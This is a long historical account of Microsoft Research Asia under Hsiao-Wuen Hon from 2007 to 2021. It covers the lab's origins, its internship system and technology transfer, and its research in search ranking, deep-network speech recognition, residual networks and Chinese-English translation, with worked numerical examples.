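# Microsoft Research Asia under Hsiao-Wuen Hon, 2007 to 2021, and the Microsoft Asia-Pacific R&D Group

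## The lab, the regional group and Hon's appointment, 1998 to 2007

Hsiao-Wuen Hon, a computer scientist who specializes in speech recognition, directed Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, from 2007 to 2021. Microsoft announced his appointment on 30 October 2007, according to the lab's news list, and Microsoft Research announced Lidong Zhou as his successor in August 2021. From 2014 Hon also chaired the Microsoft Asia-Pacific R&D Group, which includes the lab and the engineering units that build and ship software, where most of the group's people work. Hon founded neither the lab, which was nine years old when he took charge of it, nor the group, which was then almost two.

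### Why Beijing

Microsoft (1998) announced the lab on 4 November 1998 as Microsoft Research, China. The company planned to spend about $80 million on it over six years and to grow it from five employees to 100. Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who had worked at Apple, was the first director. The lab became Microsoft Research Asia in 2001.

One reason was the Chinese market. Rick Rashid, the vice-president in charge of Microsoft Research, spoke of adapting computers and software to it. A company feature published the next day (Microsoft, 1998) explained that typing was a serious obstacle because written Chinese has more than 5,000 distinct symbols. Even so, buyers in mainland China bought more than 1.5 million PCs in the first half of 1998. Lee argued that researchers living in China would understand Chinese users better. The other reason was the supply of researchers. By Microsoft's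 count, Tsinghua University, Peking University and the computing institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had more than 3,500 top doctoral-level computer scientists and doctoral students between them.

In a podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Hon explained the decision only in terms of hiring. He said the company knew it could not hire enough researchers in the United States and did not believe that all the best ones would move there, so it went to where they were, opening labs in Cambridge, England, in 1997 and Beijing in 1998. That is probably true, but it leaves out how much of the original plan concerned Chinese speech, handwriting and text input.

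The talent was also largely unproven. *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang, 2016), a Chinese magazine feature that draws on interviews with early staff, reports that before 2000 Chinese scholars published fewer than 15 papers a year, under 0.5% of the total, at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. Several Chinese scientists in America turned Lee down, saying the mainland had no environment for research. Zhang Hongjiang, then at Hewlett-Packard, wondered whether the lab was a political gift from Bill Gates to the Chinese government, and whether Chinese students would want to do research to American standards. Zhang came anyway, partly because Ya-Qin Zhang (no relation), a well-known video-coding researcher, had already accepted. By the lab's first anniversary party, nearly 20 scientists had moved back from abroad.

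### Three missions

Hon says Microsoft Research has three missions, which the Beijing lab shares with the others. The first is to advance the state of the art, much as a university does, and publish the results for anyone to use. The second is technology transfer, which means moving research results into products that separate engineering teams ship. The third is incubation, by which he means starting work on products and services that do not exist yet, so that the company keeps up with a fast-moving industry.

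Hon inherited these missions. Rashid (2010), in *Microsoft Research Update*, gives the same first two and words the third as ensuring "that Microsoft products have a future". Harry Shum, Hon's predecessor as director, gave a slightly different list in an interview with the trade magazine *eWEEK* (Taft, 2006, *A Microsoft Man on a Mission in China*). He counted two missions and treated incubation as half of the second. He also said that Rashid had defined the mission 14 years earlier and that nobody had modified it since.

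The missions conflict to some extent. Hon told the podcast that he wanted researchers to think about how far they could push a technology and to leave applications for later. He said that Microsoft had plenty of product people to think about applications, and that a researcher who aims at a reward will take steps that are too small. Shum put more weight on the company, telling Taft that the lab was "fundamentally" an industrial one and had to worry about Microsoft's future.

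The lab could afford its first mission because of where its money came from. Eric Chang, a senior director at the lab, told Microsoft in 2018 that all of the lab's funding came from the corporate budget. Chang thought that researchers at other companies could spend 30 to 80 percent of their time lobbying for money from outside or from product teams, who usually want results within a year or so. The percentages are an insider's impression, but the explanation is plausible, since researchers who don't depend on a product team for their salaries can work on things that no product team has asked for.

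### Interns and alumni

Hon said in 2018 that China had no established computer science researchers to hire when the lab opened, so the lab had to help train them. Shum said the lab also relied on young researchers because senior people with families, whether American, Canadian or Chinese, were very hard to attract to Beijing.

As a result, the lab had a small senior staff trained mostly abroad and a larger junior staff trained mostly in China. In *The Roles of Ethnic Chinese Employees in MNCs in China*, an academic case study of Microsoft, Dai (2007) counted the people on the lab's website. Eight of the 11 research managers had American doctorates, and 29 of the 31 associate researchers with doctorates had earned them in China. Most of the young researchers Dai interviewed stressed the appeal of working with accomplished scientists who had returned from overseas.

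The internship system extended this arrangement to students. Many senior researchers in Beijing, including Hon, also held professorships at leading Chinese universities, so they could take on doctoral students of their own. A student would finish the required courses at the university, then spend two or even three years at the lab doing doctoral research under a Microsoft scientist's supervision. This gave the universities supervisors with international standing. The lab also kept the students far longer than it would have in an ordinary summer internship, which gave it time to assess them before deciding whom to hire.

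Hon gave these figures in November 2018:

- about 1.5 interns for every employee
- more than 5,000 members of the alumni network, a large part of them former interns
- more than 50 founders of Chinese start-ups, five of which had reached "unicorn" status (a valuation of at least $1 billion)
- more than 30 established professors at Chinese universities
- more than 10 senior executives, mostly chief technology officers, at publicly traded IT companies

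Wang's feature, published two years earlier, reported that more than 100 former members of the lab were teaching at first-class Chinese universities and more than 500 were working at large Chinese IT companies. The figure of 30 professors may be lower because it covers only "established" ones. It is hard to say how much credit the lab deserves for these careers, because it picked from the strongest students in the country just as the Chinese internet industry took off, and some of them would have founded companies or become professors without it. Hon himself said that the timing coincided with the growth of the industry. Still, several of the most prominent people in Wang's account worked at the lab for years, including Zhang Hongjiang, later chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and Ya-Qin Zhang, later president of Baidu.

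### A bridge to the product teams

The lab found that it needed a separate organisation for technology transfer. MIT Technology Review's *Getting from 'R' to 'D'* (2005) describes how it built one in stages. At first it assigned two engineers or programmers to each of about a dozen projects, to make demonstrations for colleagues at headquarters in Redmond. In late 2001 it pooled such engineers in a Technology Transfer Group, which could send more of them to the projects that needed them. The group was still too small. Product teams often had nobody free to test and refine promising research code, or received it at the wrong point in their release cycle.

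In November 2003 the lab opened the Advanced Technology Center, in the same Beijing building, to do the intermediate work. Microsoft (2003) called it a new division of the lab. Ya-Qin Zhang, then the lab's director, proposed it to Rashid, who took the plan to Bill Gates with a request for 50 percent more staff in Beijing. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, had to approve the hiring. He removed the limit on the center's size but said the product groups should pay for it, since they would benefit. By early 2005 six of Microsoft's business divisions were funding projects by the center's engineers, while the lab's researchers were paid from the corporate budget.

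Microsoft has periodically published running totals of the lab's output. The later totals below come from Xconomy's anniversary article, *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia, Cloud Computing*; Hon's half of the 2010 presentation with Rashid; and slides of Hon's that Microsoft Research (2014) published.

| Date | Papers | Technologies transferred | Interns so far | Source |
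|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2003 | 750+ | 70+ | | Microsoft |
| Jan 2006 | | about 120 | 2,000+ | Taft |
| 2006 | 1,200+ | 201 | | Dai |
| Nov 2008 | about 3,000 | 250+ | 2,500 | Xconomy |
| 2010 | 3,000+ | 300+ | | Rashid |
| 2014 | 4,000+ | 360+ | 4,500+ | Microsoft Research |

All of these numbers come from Microsoft, and they do not fit together well. In January 2006 Shum put the number of transfers at about 120, but the company news that Dai cites gives 201 for that year. The total number of papers more than doubles between 2006 and 2008, then hardly changes for two years. The company probably changed what it counted or rounded differently. Transfers also varied in size. Rashid's examples from across Microsoft Research range from DirectX 11, a whole graphics system, to smart chart labels in Excel. The table is decent evidence that transfers were routine by the time Hon became director,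 but it does not show how much they were worth.

### The group and its two lines of authority

On 18 January 2006 Microsoft combined its Chinese research and engineering units into a China Research and Development Group and appointed Ya-Qin Zhang to lead it. *Microsoft China braces for Google* (2006), a United Press International report, put the group's starting size at more than 800 research and development staff and its annual spending at about $100 million. Zhang planned to recruit another 800 people within the year. Microsoft says the group took its present name, Asia-Pacific R&D Group, in January 2010.

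Zhang gave better coordination and communication as the main reason. Analysts saw the reorganisation as preparation to compete with Google, which had hired Kai-Fu Lee away from Microsoft in 2005, amid a lawsuit, to head a research centre in China. Their view has some support, since Taft had reported less than a week before the announcement that Shum's immediate goal was to help Microsoft catch and beat Google in search. But Dai traces the reorganisation to an older problem. Until late 2003, Microsoft's Chinese units reported to a Greater China office, which reported to an Asia-Pacific office, and staff in Beijing struggled to get proposals to the people in Redmond who could act on them. The new structure let the group's head, as a corporate vice-president, go to headquarters directly. Rivalry with Google may explain the timing and the hiring targets better than it explains the structure.

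Dai's list of the group's members included the lab, the Advanced Technology Center (by then a separate unit with its own head), an older China R&D center, and units for internet technology and hardware. In September 2007, Microsoft put the group's staff at 1,500.

The lab's director was therefore under two lines of authority, one from Microsoft Research in the United States and one from the regional group. Shum called Rashid "my boss" in January 2006, the month the group was formed, and in 2010 Rashid still presented the Beijing lab as part of Microsoft Research. Dai found that the lab's director was also one of three vice-presidents under Zhang in the group.

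Of the two lines, the research line seems to have had more influence on the lab's work. Rashid had set the lab's missions, and its money came from the corporate budget. When the Beijing lab requested more staff in 2002 and 2003, the request went through Rashid to Gates and Ballmer, although the regional group did not exist yet.

It is less clear what the group's chair controlled. In a 2011 biography of Zhang, the conference organiser APRICOT described the chair as responsible for "driving" Microsoft's research and development in the region, which by then involved more than 3,000 engineers and scientists. Microsoft had announced in 2008 that Zhang also sat on the committee that governed all its business in Greater China. These roles gave the chair real powers of coordination and representation, but they do not show that the chair chose the lab's research topics or decided which features went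 into Windows or Office. Product groups paid for development work, which suggests that they kept control over product features. In the 2018 interview, four years into his chairmanship, Hon said in passing that he was "not responsible for product".

Microsoft's current *Leadership team* page for the group also supports this. The group's chairman also runs the Software Technology Center Asia, and its chief scientist also runs the lab. Each leader probably runs one unit and coordinates with the others, in which case Hon directly ran only the lab, even as chair.

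### Hon's route to the director's office

Hon earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University under Turing Award winner Raj Reddy, according to Microsoft Research. He then led research and development at Apple for the Chinese Dictation Kit, which turned spoken Chinese into text. According to the faculty page at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), he joined Microsoft Research in 1995 as a senior researcher and worked on the company's speech engines and on SAPI, the interface through which Windows programs use them. The same page lists him as a founding member and architect of a later product division for natural interaction, where he oversaw the architecture of Microsoft Speech Server, software for voice-operated services. He also wrote the graduate textbook *Spoken Language Processing* (2001) with Xuedong Huang and Alex Acero.

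Xconomy reports that Hon helped launch the Beijing lab and did some of its early recruiting before he worked there. He moved to Beijing in 2004 as deputy managing director. *Welcome and Microsoft Research Asia Update* (Hon, 2014) lists his responsibilities in that role as research in internet search, speech and natural language, systems, and wireless and networking. By Shum's account, search was becoming one of the lab's main areas that same year, and Hon's selected publications shift from speech before the move to web search after it.

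In 2005 Hon founded the Search Technology Center, which he ran until 2007. It began as an offshoot of the lab and built Microsoft's internet search product, later called Bing, for the Asia-Pacific region. Unlike the Advanced Technology Center, which prepared inventions for product groups elsewhere to finish, Hon's center was itself a product team, and its staff worked a short walk from the researchers whose methods they could use. For about two years Hon was responsible for both search research at the lab and search engineering at the center.

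Shum left for Redmond to become vice-president for search product development, and in October 2007 Hon succeeded him as managing director. A year later the lab had about 350 full-time researchers and engineers, roughly twice as many as in 2003, and was Microsoft's largest outside Redmond. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former managing director of the lab, still headed the regional group.

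## Search products and the turn to neural networks in speech, 2007 to 2013

When Hon became director, web search was the lab's closest tie to a product, through the Search Technology Center. He had co-written a 2006 paper with five other researchers on training a search engine to rank pages.

### Learning to rank

A search engine finds the pages that might match a query and then ranks them. It describes each page by a list of numbers (one might record whether the query's words appear in the title), and a ranking model turns that list into a single score. In learning to rank, engineers train the model on pages that people have judged for relevance.

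Many early methods trained the model on pairs of pages to score the more relevant page higher. *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2006), which Hon co-wrote, pointed out two difficulties with applying one such method to search. Mistakes at the top of the results matter most, and the number of relevant pages varies from query to query, so a query with many of them can dominate the training. A year later, *Learning to Rank* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2007) proposed ListNet, which trains on the whole list of results at once. Two of its five authors, Tie-Yan Liu and Hang Li, worked at the lab, and the others were at Tsinghua University and National Taiwan University.

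Orderings are awkward to train on, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the order as it was. ListNet gets round this by turning scores into probabilities, which change smoothly. In its simplest form, it gives page j this chance of coming first:

P(j) = e^s(j) / (sum of e^s over all the pages)

where s(j) is the page's score. Suppose that judges give pages A, B and C the grades 2, 1 and 0, while a half-trained model scores them 1, 2 and 0, which wrongly puts B on top.

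| Page | Judges' grade | Chance of first place, from the grades | Model's score | Chance of first place, from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.245 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.665 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

Training reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets of chances, which is large when the model gives a low probability to something the judges consider likely. Here it is −(0.665 ln 0.245 + 0.245 ln 0.665 + 0.090 ln 0.090), or about 1.25. The lowest possible value is 0.83, which the model reaches when its chances match the judges' exactly. The slope of the cross-entropy for each score is the model's chance minus the judges' chance: −0.42 for A, +0.42 for B and 0 for C. One full step against the slope moves A's score to 1.42 and B's to 1.58, and the cross-entropy falls to 0.97. A second step puts A ahead, at 1.67 against 1.34. (In practice the scores come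 from a neural network, so training adjusts the network's weights and the scores follow.)

Liu (2009) describes a fuller version that compares the probabilities of whole orderings. Under the judges' grades, the order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.486, where 0.731 is the chance that B beats C once A has taken first place. Under the model's scores, the same order has a probability of only 0.216. Three pages have six possible orderings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so ListNet normally uses only the probabilities for the top place or the top few. Liu concedes that this discards information about the rest of the list. He also notes that ListNet's loss gives no explicit extra weight to the top positions, which was one of the two difficulties described in the 2006 paper.

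### What reached Bing

In the 2007 experiments ListNet ranked better than the pairwise methods, but no source shows that Bing used it. The rankers Microsoft shipped came from a different line of work. In Microsoft Research's *RankNet*, Chris Burges of the Redmond lab recalls that researchers there began working with Microsoft's web search team in 2004 and that together they shipped three generations of ranking algorithms. The first, RankNet, was a neural network that learned from pairs of pages. Its successor, LambdaRank, scaled each pair's adjustment by how much swapping the two pages would change a quality measure weighted towards the first few results. The third generation replaced the neural network with ensembles of decision trees. Burges does not mention ListNet. It may have influenced Bing's engineers indirectly, as published research often does, but that is a guess.

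There is better evidence for several less celebrated projects. The lab and the Bing team spent years on Tiger, a redesign of the system that serves Bing's index to take full advantage of solid-state disks. Hon reported in *Microsoft Research Asia* (2011) that it saved tens of millions of dollars. In the same review, he said that Engkoo, the lab's language-assistance project, was moving to the Bing product team as Bing Dictionary and brought significant query traffic to Bing in China. The savings and the traffic are Hon's claims about his own lab's work, but he names specific projects and the team that took them over.

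The lab also worked on filters for Bing's image search, which Hon (2012) described in *Microsoft Research Asia Update*. Users could ask for clip art, line drawings or a main colour. The clip-art filter worked in stages, removing images with complicated backgrounds, then those with complicated shapes or textures, then photographs, then images full of text. The remaining images were clip art, but often unattractive. The researchers noticed that good examples tended to have the word "clipart" or "cartoon" near them, so they added a separate ranker for the surrounding text.

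In 2010 Microsoft credited its research division with a large-scale image-search system and parts of Bing Maps, among other things, but did not say which laboratory built them.

The clip-art filter used hand-written rules and a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and no deep networks. Hon presented the filter in August 2012, when the lab's speech researchers had been working with deep networks for almost two years.

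### How speech recognizers worked before 2010

A speech recognizer has to find the words that most probably produced a recording. The standard design cut the recording into short frames. It treated each word as a chain of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and gave each phoneme three successive states. This is a hidden Markov model, "hidden" because the recognizer must infer the states from the sound.

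A phoneme sounds different depending on its neighbours, so engineers gave each combination of a phoneme and its neighbours its own states. No training set had enough examples of every combination, so they merged similar states into shared ones called senones. A large system has thousands of senones. For each senone, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) gave the likelihood of a frame of sound. The mixtures could not make good use of several neighbouring frames at once because they work poorly with long lists of input numbers, as Yu, Seide and Li explain in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2012).

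Researchers had tried replacing the mixtures with neural networks since the early 1990s. Those networks had only one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and predicted plain phonemes, and conventional systems overtook them.

Microsoft's return to the idea began in Redmond in late 2009, when Li Deng, a researcher there, invited Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Hinton had published an effective way of training many-layered networks in 2006. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that the early results were only slightly better than those of the best existing system on the same test. But the two systems made very different mistakes, which suggested that the networks were picking up something new.

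George Dahl, one of Hinton's students, joined the Redmond team as an intern in June 2010. After discussions with Deng and Alex Acero, Hon's textbook co-author, Dong Yu then proposed that the network predict senones directly. Speech researchers had long assumed there were too many senones for this to work. On a voice-search task with 24 hours of training speech and 761 senones, the network made 16% fewer errors than a conventional system.

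The new network takes in several neighbouring frames and gives a probability for every senone. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the likelihood of the sound given the senone, so the recognizer divides each probability by how common that senone is in the training data. If the network gives one senone a probability of 0.30 and another 0.20, but the first makes up 3% of the training frames and the second 1%, the results are 10 and 20, so the second senone is the better match for the sound. The rest of the recognizer stays the same, which made the change easy to adopt because companies could keep most of the speech systems they had already built, as Microsoft Research pointed out in 2014.

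### The Switchboard experiment

In October 2010 Yu presented these results to colleagues at the Beijing lab and described the next problem, how to train on much more data. The talk excited Frank Seide, a senior researcher there, and he joined the project, according to Janie Chang's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (2011). Seide had experience with large-vocabulary recognition and setting up benchmarks. He, Yu and Gang Li, an engineer at the lab, tried the method on Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations. Switchboard is a much harder test than short voice queries because people on the phone hesitate and restart their sentences.

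The team used 309 hours of training speech and raised the number of senones from 761 to 9,304. It still needed a conventional recognizer, which it trained first and used to label every frame with a senone. It then trained the network to predict those labels. Halfway through, the team used the network to relabel the frames. One network, with more than 66 million connections, was the largest yet for speech recognition, and training took about 20 days. Seide told Chang that he had hoped for a gain of 16% to 20% and had impatiently tested new versions every few hours.

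Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the word error rate on the main test fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. That is 8.9 percentage points, and 8.9 / 27.4 is about 0.325, so the network removed almost a third of the errors. (The paper gives the reduction as 33%.) The team's 2012 summary has results for five sets of recordings:

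| Test recordings | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, main test | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Telephone calls, second part of the same test | 37.6% | 27.5% | 27% |
| Telephone calls, 2000 test | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | 26% |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | 28% |

The team had trained the network only on telephone conversations, but most of the gain carried over to voicemail and teleconferences. Depth also helped, as a network with a single hidden layer and the same number of parameters had an error rate five percentage points higher.

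The comparison is fair because both systems had the same training speech and made one pass over each recording. The group's best conventional system had already reached 18.6% on the main test, but it had needed about six times as much training speech, several passes and adjustment to each speaker. The network's main advantage over that system was that it needed much less data and effort. On the second part of the test, the older system was still ahead, at 25.2%.

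Researchers in Redmond, with help from Toronto, supplied the method and the first evidence that it worked, and Yu stayed on as a co-author of the Switchboard paper. Seide and Li in Beijing led the effort to scale it up and showed that it also worked on a benchmark that other speech groups recognized. Hinton's layer-by-layer pre-training, part of the original method, turned out to matter less than people first thought. Deng and his co-authors report that it is unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labelled speech.

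### Tianjin and Skype Translator

The lab was working on speech translation before it turned to deep networks. Microsoft Research's *How technology can bridge language gaps* recounts that Seide and a colleague, Kit Thambiratnam, had built a system to transcribe and translate telephone meetings between Beijing and Redmond. They had noticed that the Chinese participants often got lost when the Redmond engineers talked among themselves. Their prototype, The Translating! Telephone, appeared in public at Microsoft's TechFest in 2010.

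On 25 October 2012 Rashid ended a talk at the lab's annual conference in Tianjin with eight sentences of English, which an audience of about 2,000 then heard in Chinese. Knies writes in *Microsoft Research Asia Wows Asia Pacific Academics* that the auditorium "erupted". Rashid explained the system two weeks later in *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*. A deep-network recognizer turned his English into text, translation software found Chinese equivalents for the words and put them into Chinese order, and a synthesizer spoke the result in an imitation of his voice. Microsoft researchers had built the synthetic voice from a few hours of speech by a native Chinese speaker and about an hour of Rashid's earlier speeches.

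Rashid wrote that the new recognizer cut errors by more than 30%, from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight, and called this the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979. Those word rates are a little generous, since a 30% cut would leave errors in about one word in six or seven.

Rashid helped the system by speaking in grammatical sentences and pausing after each one. The team had also customized the translation software to fit the content of his speech, according to Dendi (2012), *Breakthroughs in Translating Speech from our Research Teams*. A Microsoft Research timeline puts the recognizer's error rate in rehearsal below 7%, far lower than on ordinary telephone calls. Language Log's *Speech-to-speech translation* describes the demonstration as an evolutionary step, a new version of a long-established combination of technologies. That seems right about the system as a whole,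 although its speech recognizer had just improved by an unusually large amount.

Much of this work was done at the Beijing lab. Frank Soong's team made the voice, Dongdong Zhang built the translation engine, and Seide worked on the recognition. The demonstration became a product mainly in Redmond. In about 2013 Eric Rudder, then Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, pressed for a usable version, and the job went to Arul Menezes's machine translation team there.

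Conversation was harder to translate than a prepared talk because people hesitate, go back and restart. A raw transcript also has no punctuation to mark where sentences end. Menezes's team therefore had to turn spoken language into a form that a system built for written text could handle. Lewis (2016) likewise argues in *Skype Translator* that the product took more than joining the components together. Microsoft Research called the Beijing lab's contribution, Seide's models of conversational speech, critical to the first public demonstration, a call in English and German on 27 May 2014. A preview for English and Spanish followed on 15 December 2014, and the translator began to reach all Skype desktop users in October 2015.

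Other speech products had used deep networks earlier. Dendi wrote in November 2012 that MAVIS, a commercial service for indexing audio and video, already used them. In 2013 they improved Bing's voice search on Windows Phone, and Microsoft (2013) said that it had also used them for voice search on the Xbox One.

### Hon's part in the change

The accounts from the time describe researchers starting the move to deep networks in speech themselves, and no source shows Hon directing it. Seide joined in after hearing a talk by Yu that he liked, and the translation project grew out of a problem that Seide and Thambiratnam had noticed in their own meetings.

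Hon's public summaries also suggest that he was not driving the lab's speech work. His review of 2011 covers Kinect, Tiger, Engkoo and a prize-winning networking paper but leaves out the Switchboard result, which the lab's researchers had presented four months earlier. His August 2012 slides have long sections on modelling hair from photographs and mapping Beijing with taxi data, but they mention neural networks only as one use of a programming language for graphics processors. Hon may have left the speech work out for reasons of publicity or timing, but a director who was driving it would probably have mentioned it.

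Still, Hon probably knew what his speech researchers were doing and supported it, at least by letting them continue. He had spent much of his career on speech recognition, and the same slides list Soong's speech group directly under his name, while most of the other research groups came under one of his deputies. The Beijing group also licensed 2,000 hours of transcribed telephone calls for the translation project, and the lab must have paid for them. In his next year-end review, *Microsoft Research Asia* (2012), Hon called Rashid's demonstration the highlight of the conference and credited "joint efforts" with the Redmond lab.

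## Image recognition, translation and Office under Hon's joint leadership, 2014 to 2018

On 9 September 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu announced that it had hired Ya-Qin Zhang, chairman of the Asia-Pacific R&D Group, as its president for new business. Baidu (2014) put the group's staff at more than 3,000 scientists and engineers. Perez, in *Microsoft's man in China defects to search powerhouse Baidu*, reports that the announcement came just after a Chinese regulator had given Microsoft 20 days to explain itself in an antitrust investigation.

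Hon succeeded Zhang as chairman of the Asia-Pacific R&D Group in 2014 and continued to run the lab. He was the first person to hold both posts, since Shum was already running the lab when Microsoft formed the group in 2006.

There is little sign that the joint post helped technology transfer, although it gave one person a say over both the researchers and many of the engineers who might use their work. Microsoft's accounts of transfers from these years describe researchers dealing directly with product teams, as they had before 2014, and none credits the joint post. The lab still answered to Microsoft Research in the United States. Linn's *At Microsoft Research Asia, artificial intelligence is informing, and informed by, the human experience* lists the lab among the responsibilities of Peter Lee, who described a strategy of organising research around a specific goal, such as Skype Translator.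 That strategy came from the research division, and the translator project was under way before Hon became chairman.

### Learned rectifiers

The lab's best-known results of the period came from four people in its Visual Computing Group. Jian Sun and Kaiming He were staff researchers, while Xiangyu Zhang and Shaoqing Ren were interns from Chinese universities, on the long placements the lab had run for years.

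The lab's researchers tested their systems on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 100,000 for the final test. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. In the 2014 ImageNet contest, the lab's team had a top-5 error of 8.06%, compared with 6.66% for the winner.

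Their networks were convolutional, which means that each layer slides small filters across the image. A rectifier then keeps each positive result and replaces each negative one with zero. In February 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, proposed letting the network learn what to do with the negative numbers:

f(y) = y if y is positive, and a × y otherwise

The network learns the slope a along with its other weights. If a is 0.25, an input of −2 becomes −0.5 instead of 0. In a 14-layer network, learning one slope per layer added only 13 parameters and cut top-1 error, the share of images whose top prediction is wrong, from 33.82% to 32.71%.

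The paper's second idea concerned the random weights that a network has before training. If these are too small, the signal fades as it passes through the layers, and if they are too large, it explodes. For a unit with n inputs, the paper derives

variance out = ½ × n × (variance of the weights) × variance in

where the ½ is there because a rectifier discards the negative half of the signal. To keep the variance steady, the weights need a variance of 2/n. A 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels has 2,304 inputs, so its weights should have a standard deviation of √(2/2,304), or about 0.029. An earlier method used 1/n, which ignores the rectifier and so halves the variance at every layer. After 30 layers about a billionth would be left. In the experiments a 30-layer network learned nothing with the older method but trained with the new one.

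The team's best single network had a top-5 error of 5.71%, and a combination of six networks reached 4.94%. The learned slopes contributed fairly little to these results. They cut the error of one large network from 6.51% to 6.28%, while adding more filters to a slightly deeper version cut it from 6.27% to 5.71%.

### The comparison with people

The result drew attention because an earlier study had put human error on ImageNet at 5.1%. That figure came from one person, who had practised on the validation images and could see 13 examples of each category while labelling. The person labelled a random sample of 1,500 test images and got about 77 wrong. Given sampling error alone, the person's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to just over 6%, so a lead of 0.16 points is too small to mean much.

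The paper warns that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general. Many human mistakes came from not knowing that a category existed or from confusing similar ones, such as the 120 breeds of dog. The network was good at breeds but made mistakes on images that people find easy, especially where context mattered. It missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. Sun told Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, that people easily tell a sheep from a cow, but that computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

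### Residual networks

The new starting weights made it possible to train the 30-layer network, but the rectifier paper reported a top-1 error of 38.56% for it, worse than the 14-layer network's 33.82%. The team therefore made its contest-scale networks wider and stopped at 22 layers.

This was puzzling, because a deeper network should be able to do at least as well as a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged. In December 2015 the same four researchers returned to the problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which showed that the deeper networks had higher error even on the images they were trained on. That rules out overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Instead, the training method was failing to find a solution that the researchers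 knew existed.

They changed what each block of layers had to learn. A residual connection carries the block's input x around the block and adds it to the output:

y = F(x) + x

Here F(x) is what the layers in the block compute. If the ideal output for an input of 5 is 5.2, the layers in a plain block have to produce 5.2, while those in a residual block only have to produce the difference of 0.2. If the block should leave its input unchanged, training can push the residual block's weights towards zero. A plain block would have to learn to reproduce its input through several layers of filters and rectifiers, which seems to be hard.

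The cleanest test compared networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without the connections. The connections in this test added no parameters, so each pair of networks was the same size. These are the top-1 errors on the validation images:

| Layers | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the connections barely changed the final error, though the network learned faster. Going from 18 to 34 layers slightly raised the error without the connections but lowered it by nearly three points with them.

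It is less clear why residual networks work. Microsoft said in its announcement that signals vanish as they pass through many layers. But the researchers argued in their paper that vanishing signals were probably not the problem with deep plain networks, because these networks already used a technique that keeps signals from vanishing, and the researchers had checked that the training signals did not vanish either. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work. They also found that the layers in residual blocks generally made only small changes to the signal, which fits the idea that small corrections are easier to learn.

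Earlier networks had also used shortcuts between layers. Another group's "highway networks", which the paper describes as concurrent work, had shortcuts with learned gates that could close. The lab's shortcuts were simpler and always open, and its networks kept improving at much greater depths.

The team won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. Its entry combined six networks, only two of which had 152 layers, though people often attribute the score to a single 152-layer network. A single 152-layer network scored 4.49% on the validation images and needed less computation than the 16- and 19-layer networks of a leading 2014 entrant. The team also won the contest's detection and localization tasks. On COCO, a separate benchmark for finding objects in pictures, replacing an older network with a 101-layer residual one raised the standard score from 21.2% to 27.2%.

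Adding layers could still make a network less accurate. On a set of small images, a network with 1,202 layers had an error rate of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for one with 110. The researchers attributed this to overfitting.

All four soon left the lab. Kaiming He went to Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2016, Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii, and Ren co-founded Momenta, which develops self-driving technology. As with speech, no source shows Hon choosing the problem or the method. In Eckel's article, he praises the group's papers and its contributions to products.

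### The claim of human parity in translation

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that a research system had matched people at translating news from Chinese to English. Microsoft (2018) credited three research teams, two in Beijing and one in Redmond. At the Beijing lab, Ming Zhou headed a natural language group and Tie-Yan Liu, the co-author of ListNet, headed a machine learning team. Arul Menezes led the translation team in Redmond. The paper on the system has 24 authors, including Frank Seide and Dongdong Zhang, who had both worked on the Tianjin speech demonstration.

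The system started from a standard neural translator, and the teams added several methods to improve its translations. In dual learning, one model translates a Chinese sentence into English and a second model tries to recover the original. The first model is rewarded according to how good the recovery is, so it can learn from untranslated Chinese text. A deliberation network writes a draft translation and then revises it. In another method, a model that writes from left to right is trained to agree with one that writes from right to left. The final system pooled candidate translations from nine models and picked the best.

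*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one translation, and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers' system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, a statistical tie. Microsoft's public translator scored 56.0 and Google's 54.1. The researchers wrote that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects, and that parity does not mean a translation is free of errors.

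The definition is the weak point, because a test can fail to find a difference either when the translations are equally good or when the test is not sensitive enough to tell them apart. Microsoft released its data, and within months two groups had used it to argue that the test was not sensitive enough.

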